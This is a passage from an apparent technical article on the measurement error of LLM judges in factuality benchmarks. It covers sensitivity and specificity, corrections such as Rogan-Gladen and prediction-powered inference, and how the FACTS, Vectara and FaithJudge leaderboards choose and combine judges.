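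The raw score is a linear function of the true score, with slope $\text{Se}+\text{Sp}-1$. If the judge makes errors at the same rates on two systems, the gap between their raw scores is the true gap multiplied by this slope.

Lee and colleagues use the example of a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, which gives a slope of 0.6. Systems with true scores of 0.80 and 0.90 then get raw scores of 0.78 and 0.84, so a ten-point gap shrinks to six. A system with no supported claims would still score 0.30, and a perfect one only 0.90. The raw score is too high when the true score is below 0.75, correct at 0.75, and too low above it.

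The two systems stay in the right order, but the smaller gap is harder to distinguish from chance. For systems with true scores near 0.85, detecting the gap would require more than three times as many claims as with a perfect judge.

The slope also equals twice the judge's balanced accuracy minus one. The best average balanced accuracy on the LLM-AggreFact leaderboard in November 2026 was 79.5%, which gives a slope of 0.59. Even a judge that accurate would shrink the measured gap between two systems by about 40%. Mistakes in the human labels lower measured balanced accuracy, so the true slope may be somewhat higher.

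### A 5% error rate that looks like 17%

When nearly all of a system's output is sound, false alarms can outnumber real errors. FaithJudge, which shows the judge annotated summaries of the same article, accepted 176 of 203 sound summaries and rejected 322 of 396 unsound ones. It therefore caught 81% of the unsound summaries and wrongly flagged 13% of the sound ones. For a system with 5% unsound summaries, those rates give

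$$0.05\times0.813+0.95\times0.133\approx0.167.$$

The leaderboard would show an error rate of about 17%, and three quarters of the flagged summaries would be sound. A system with twice as many unsound summaries would have a reported rate of 20%, so halving the real errors would lower the reported rate by only three points.

The bias reverses for very weak systems. At these rates, the judge flags too few of a system's summaries once more than about 42% of them are unsound. Tamber and colleagues did find that FaithJudge flagged too few summaries from Command-R, Mistral and Qwen.

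These error rates come from FaithBench's deliberately difficult articles, and they don't hold for the whole FaithJudge leaderboard. *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) lists hallucination rates for 12 models, from 6.26% to 20.74%. Six of the 12 are below 13%, which would be impossible if the judge wrongly flagged 13% of sound summaries. Correcting the lowest rate with the FaithBench figures would give about −10%. The leaderboard also includes other tasks and sources, where the judge's false-alarm rate is evidently lower.

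If the published error rates apply to a benchmark, every raw score should lie between $1-\text{Sp}$ and $\text{Se}$, apart from sampling error. Checking this requires only the raw scores and the published rates.

### Inverting the formula

Solving the equation for the true score gives

$$\hat\theta=\frac{p+\text{Sp}-1}{\text{Se}+\text{Sp}-1}.$$

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, and Lee and colleagues apply it to language-model judges. With their example judge, a raw score of 0.78 becomes (0.78 − 0.30)/0.6 = 0.80. The correction assumes the judge is better than chance, which makes the slope positive.

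In practice, researchers have to estimate sensitivity and specificity from a calibration set, which makes the corrected score less certain. If the judge has assessed $n$ claims from the system and the calibration set has $m_0$ unsupported and $m_1$ supported claims, the variance is approximately

$$\text{Var}(\hat\theta)\approx\frac{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n}+(1-\hat\theta)^2\,\dfrac{\text{Sp}(1-\text{Sp})}{m_0}+\hat\theta^2\,\dfrac{\text{Se}(1-\text{Se})}{m_1}}{(\text{Se}+\text{Sp}-1)^2}.$$

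A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side. Lee and colleagues adjust it slightly for small samples and keep it between 0 and 1. The first term shrinks as the judge assesses more claims, which takes little effort, but the other two shrink only when people label more claims. The squared slope in the denominator magnifies the remaining uncertainty. A weak judge has a small slope, so its interval is very wide.

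In an example from Lee and colleagues, the raw score is 0.3 and the calibration set has equal numbers of supported and unsupported claims. They say an interval narrower than 0.1 takes about 200 human labels. But their formula gives a width of 0.13 for 200 labels in total, and the width falls below 0.1 only at about 360 labels, or 180 for each kind of claim. They may therefore mean 200 labels for each kind.

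The example is also unusually favourable, because a raw score of 0.3 corrects to exactly 0, so about half the interval falls below zero and is cut off. For a system with a true score of 0.5, an interval of the same width requires about 640 labels.

Dividing the labels unevenly between supported and unsupported claims can narrow the interval. When the raw score is low, most of the uncertainty comes from specificity, so Lee and colleagues put more of the labels on unsupported claims. In their example, putting about 160 of the 200 labels there reduces the interval's width from 0.13 to about 0.11. When most claims are supported, more labels should go to supported claims.

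People have to label claims to find the unsupported ones. If 5% of a system's claims are unsupported, they must check about 2,000 to find 100. Checking only the claims that the judge rejected would be quicker, but it would make the judge seem to have caught every unsupported claim.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference corrects the raw score by the average difference between human and judge. In its simplest form,

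$$\hat\theta_{\text{PPI}}=p+\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{m}(z_j-\hat z_j),$$

where $z_j$ is the human label for calibration claim $j$ and $\hat z_j$ is the judge's verdict, with 1 for supported and 0 for unsupported. If people accept 50% of the calibration claims and the judge accepts 60%, the method subtracts 10 points from the raw score.

It doesn't divide by the slope, so it usually needs fewer labels. The table shows roughly how many labels each method needs for a 95% interval 0.1 wide, if people label a random sample of the system's own claims and the judge can assess as many others as necessary. The numbers come from applying the standard large-sample formulas to Lee and colleagues' example judge.

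| Method | True score 0.5 | True score 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Rogan and Gladen's correction | 640 | 435 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 292 | 179 |
| Human labels alone, without a judge | 384 | 138 |

With this judge, Rogan and Gladen's correction needs more labels than human evaluation alone. Lee and colleagues calculate that, when sensitivity and specificity are equal, the correction needs fewer labels only if both exceed about 85% and the true score is not extreme. If both are 90%, the true score must be between 17% and 83%, and many factuality scores are above 83%. On their conference poster, they plot several current judges by how well they predict people's preferences between chatbot answers. None is accurate enough for the correction to save labels, though the stronger ones come closer.

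The case for Rogan and Gladen's correction is that its labels may be reusable. If a judge has the same sensitivity and specificity on every system, one calibration set can correct a hundred scores. Prediction-powered inference can't do this when the systems have different true scores. Suppose the calibration set has a true score of $\theta_Q$ and the new system has $\theta_P$. If the judge's error rates are the same on both, the bias is

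$$(2-\text{Se}-\text{Sp})(\theta_Q-\theta_P).$$

With the example judge and a calibration set in which 50% of the claims are supported, the method would estimate a score of 0.74 for a system whose true score is 0.90. It also adds the same constant to every system's score, so on a leaderboard with a single calibration set, the gaps between systems would stay as compressed as before.

Lee and colleagues show the same problem in a simulation. They hold the true score at 0.5 in the test data and vary it from 0.25 to 0.75 in the calibration set. Of the five estimators they compare, only Rogan and Gladen's correction stays unbiased.

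That result covers changes in the share of supported claims when the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. On harder or more heavily paraphrased claims, sensitivity and specificity change as well, and Rogan and Gladen's correction becomes biased too. Lee and colleagues suggest measuring the error rates separately for groups such as short and long answers, which helps if researchers know what causes the errors and have labels for every group.

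Prediction-powered inference avoids the problem when people label a random sample of the claims the benchmark is scoring. The average difference between their labels and the judge's scores then gives the right correction, however the judge's errors vary from claim to claim. The method works with both yes/no verdicts and graded scores. It is therefore the better choice when people can provide new labels for each system, though human labels alone are better if the judge is weak.

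### When the judge treats systems differently

So far, the judge has made errors at the same rates on every system. If the rates differ, the benchmark can rank two systems in the wrong order.

| System | True score | Sensitivity | Specificity | Raw score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.795 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.820 |

This could happen if system B stays close to the wording of its sources. Judges tend to accept claims that share many words with the evidence, so B would get credit for more of its correct claims and more of its mistakes. At scores this high, an extra point of sensitivity adds about 0.8 of a point to the raw score, while a lost point of specificity adds only about 0.2. Applying the same correction to both systems can't restore the order, because a higher raw score always gives a higher corrected score.

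Godbole and Jia found signs of such differences. On one set of news summaries, GPT-4 Turbo, as the judge, overstated the room for improvement by 7.3 points for small systems but by only 0.8 points for GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. A judge with the same error rates for every system would normally produce the opposite pattern, overstating errors most for the systems that make the fewest.

Judges with similar balanced accuracy also gave very different totals. On TofuEval-MediaSum, a set of dialogue summaries, all five judges had balanced accuracy between 68% and 72%, but GPT-4 Turbo understated the room for improvement by 12.3 points and MiniCheck-RoBERTa overstated it by 11.2.

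The errors grew to 18.3 and 21.2 points when a summary counted as supported only if every sentence in it was supported. Small mistakes accumulate under that rule. A judge with 95% sensitivity and independent errors would pass only 60% of fully supported ten-sentence answers.

The rankings were more reliable. Godbole and Jia checked whether each judge's labels showed statistically significant differences between the same pairs of systems as the human labels. GPT-4 Turbo was wrong on about 26% of pairs on average and Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B on about 20%, but no judge reversed a difference that was significant in the human labels. This is only mildly reassuring, because most pairs were too close to separate and no dataset had more than six systems.

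They also tested three adjustments to reduce the errors, using Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B on RAGTruth. They fitted each adjustment to one system and applied it to the other five. The table gives the average error in a system's estimated hallucination rate, in percentage points, across all choices of the system used for fitting. The second column of figures uses the same correction as Rogan and Gladen's.

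| Source of the texts | No adjustment | Correction by error rates | Threshold that matches the human total | Threshold with best balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN and Daily Mail articles | 3.9 | 15.3 | 1.9 | 14.8 |
| Search questions | 14.4 | 7.2 | 3.4 | 20.2 |
| Recent news | 3.0 | 10.5 | 2.3 | 10.2 |
| Business data from Yelp | 15.4 | 26.9 | 6.0 | 19.3 |

The correction made the results worse on three of the four sets, partly because there were too few unsupported claims. When Godbole and Jia measured the error rates on GPT-3.5 Turbo, the system with the fewest hallucinations, the average error on the CNN and Daily Mail articles reached 65.6 points. They advise against using the best system for calibration.

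Setting the threshold so that the judge's total matched the human total reduced the error on all four sets. This threshold balances wrong acceptances against wrong rejections for the first system, so it also works for other systems with similar scores, but the gaps between systems remain compressed. The threshold with the best balanced accuracy increased the error on all four sets, so choosing a threshold that way can make benchmark scores less accurate.

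The correction worked much better for Lee and colleagues, who used GPT-4.1-mini to estimate how often people preferred each of six chatbots to a rival. It brought the average bias close to zero, probably because they measured the judge's error rates on each chatbot's own comparisons, while Godbole and Jia used error rates from another system. But the correction also produced intervals 18 to 27 points wide, too wide to separate similar models.

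### How FACTS chooses and combines judges

FACTS Grounding, the part of Google's suite that tests answers about a supplied document, originally used three judges from different companies. The second version, described by Cheng and colleagues, keeps the same questions but slightly changes the judging prompt and uses two newer judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5. The table compares the old and new judges on the 320 human-rated responses used to choose the new pair. Its counts are calculated from the published precision and recall.

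| Judge | Version | Grounded responses accepted | Ungrounded responses rejected | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1 | 249 of 252 | 10 of 68 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 223 of 252 | 20 of 68 | 0.18 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1 | 198 of 252 | 19 of 68 | 0.07 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2 | 210 of 252 | 33 of 68 | 0.32 |
| GPT-5 | 2 | 183 of 252 | 46 of 68 | 0.40 |

Averaging the judges' scores also averages their slopes. On these responses, the original three judges would have reduced a ten-point gap to about 1.3 points, and the current two would reduce it to about 3.6. Changing the judges was a large improvement, but with only 68 ungrounded responses in the sample, the current pair's combined slope of 0.36 could easily be off by 0.1.

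Averaging the two judges gives a lower slope than using GPT-5 alone, but it reduces favouritism, since models tend to rate their own outputs highly. If one judge adds four points to its maker's models and the other doesn't, the average adds only two.

However, it doesn't help models from other companies. Models from Google and OpenAI, which make the two judges, hold the top four places on the grounding test, but OpenAI's o4-mini and o3 hold the bottom two. The main results don't list each judge's scores separately, so they can't show whether favouritism affects the scores.

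The error rates may also differ on the leaderboard. If they were the same there, no system could score below about 42% before the check for evasive answers, yet the final scores of o3 and o4-mini are 36.2% and 29.3%. Evasive answers may explain some of the gap. Most models' published intervals extend about two points either way, roughly what sampling 1,900 responses would produce, so they seem to leave out uncertainty about the judges.

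FACTS also tests answers about images. Its judge compares each answer with a list of essential facts written by people and looks for contradictions with the list, the image or common knowledge. The judge passed 64% of the answers that human raters said covered enough of the facts, and 82% of those they said had no contradiction. An answer must pass both checks, so a flawless model might score no more than 64%. The judge probably passes clear, complete answers more often than borderline ones, which would raise that ceiling. Even so, some of the gap between the best published score, 46.9%, and 100% may come from judge errors.

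For FACTS questions that models answer from memory, Cheng and colleagues compared three gradings by Gemini 2.5 Pro with a panel of Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and Grok 4. Both methods ranked the models in the same order, so the researchers kept the single judge. This finding may not extend to grounding, because checking a long response against a document is much harder than matching a short answer to a known one.

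### Vectara's two leaderboards

Vectara uses one judge for its main leaderboard, a commercial version of its own hallucination detector, HHEM. An outside guide for developers, dev.co's *hallucination leaderboard*, lists the version as HHEM-2.3 and the latest update as May 2026. Vectara's announcement of the current leaderboard has no figures on how often the detector agrees with people.

Tamber and colleagues tested an older open version, HHEM-2.1-Open, on whole summaries from three datasets. Its balanced accuracy was 64.4%, 69.4% and 76.6%, which gives slopes between 0.29 and 0.53. The commercial version may well be more accurate.

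When Vectara announced the leaderboard, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest hallucination rate, 3.3%. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 were all above 10%, and Gemini 3 Pro was at 13.6%. The 3.3% includes any false alarms, so the detector must have rarely flagged Flash-Lite's sound summaries, but we can't tell from it how many unsound ones the detector missed. The larger models may add more unsupported material, or they may paraphrase more and trigger more false alarms. Distinguishing these explanations would require human labels for summaries from both kinds of model.

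Vectara's second leaderboard uses FaithJudge, with o3-mini as its only judge. Tamber and colleagues tested adding Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick as judges. Taking a majority vote sometimes improved agreement with people, but o3-mini alone did better on questions about supplied passages, and they kept the single judge to save money. They saw little sign that judges favoured their own responses. Gemini 2.0 Flash judged 29 of o3-mini's responses and 31 of its own to be hallucinated, while the other two judges both ranked Gemini 2.0 Flash first.

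They also ranked the ten models in FaithBench by human labels. FaithJudge's ranking put 6 of the 45 model pairs in the opposite order (Kendall's tau 0.73), and the older HHEM leaderboard put 16 (tau 0.29). The comparison favours FaithJudge because it was given human notes on the same articles, while the HHEM ranking came from a larger set.

The leaderboards also treat refusals differently. Vectara leaves them out of its main hallucination rate but publishes the share of articles each model summarised. The FaithJudge leaderboard and FACTS count invalid or evasive responses as failures. A model that often refuses could therefore rank well on Vectara's leaderboard and badly on the other two, even if the judges made no errors.

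### What happens when the judge changes

In *Damage Predicts Recovery*, Ye, Hazra and colleagues (2026) studied methods of compressing language models to make them cheaper to run. Their "calibration data" is text that guides the compression. Two judges graded the compressed models' answers to questions about financial reports, first DeepSeek-V4-Pro and then Claude Sonnet 5.

Claude's scores were 4 to 15 points higher. All the statistically significant differences between types of compression data kept their direction and stayed significant.

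One of the researchers also labelled 504 answers without seeing either judge's verdict. After weighting, DeepSeek agreed with these labels 91.4% of the time and Claude 90.0%. When the judges disagreed with the researcher, DeepSeek tended to be stricter and Claude more lenient. Two judges can therefore agree with people almost equally often and still produce very different totals.

The result is good evidence that absolute scores depend on the judge, but weaker evidence that rankings don't. These judges graded answers instead of deciding whether evidence supported a claim. Some differences were also very large, with one family of compression methods cutting accuracy on numerical questions by more than 40 points. Versions of the same model probably write alike too, which would keep the judge's error rates similar across them. Neighbouring models on a factuality leaderboard are often only a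 point or two apart and may write very differently.

### What to report about a judge

A benchmark should publish the judge's sensitivity and specificity, with the counts behind them, because an agreement rate isn't enough to correct a score. The human labels should cover the benchmark's own material and several systems, including weak ones so that there are enough unsupported claims. Annotators should not see the judge's verdicts before they label.

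Benchmark reports should give the raw score next to any corrected score, with an interval for the corrected score that includes uncertainty about the judge's error rates. They should also give the judge's exact model version, prompt and threshold, and the rules for partial support and refusals. If the maintainers change the judge, they should score some of the old responses with both judges, so that readers can separate the effect of the new judge from real improvement in the models.

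Godbole and Jia argue that people should check the judge's verdicts on both systems before claiming that one hallucinates less than the other. They also recommend sampling claims with high and low word overlap and, if the judge reads a document in pieces, testing claims that draw on distant parts of it. Human labels are most useful when two systems have close scores, because a small difference in the judge's error rates on the two systems could reverse their ranking.

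*Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs* (Perez, 2026) comes close to this standard. The benchmark tests whether 16 model configurations stick to a supplied description of a neighbourhood. Claude Fable 5.1 labelled each claim by whether it came from the description and whether it was correct. Perez independently labelled 2,203 claims drawn from across all the configurations and agreed with the judge on 85.0%, with a kappa of 0.69. The two sets of labels ranked the configurations by error rate almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.96, though the configurations differed widely in quality, which makes it easier for rankings to agree.

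Perez also reports that the judge chose the harsher label in 65% of the disagreements, and warns readers to allow for this in the absolute error rates. Perez has released both sets of labels, so anyone can calculate the judge's error rates for each configuration. But there was only one human annotator, so the labels can't show how often two people would have agreed.
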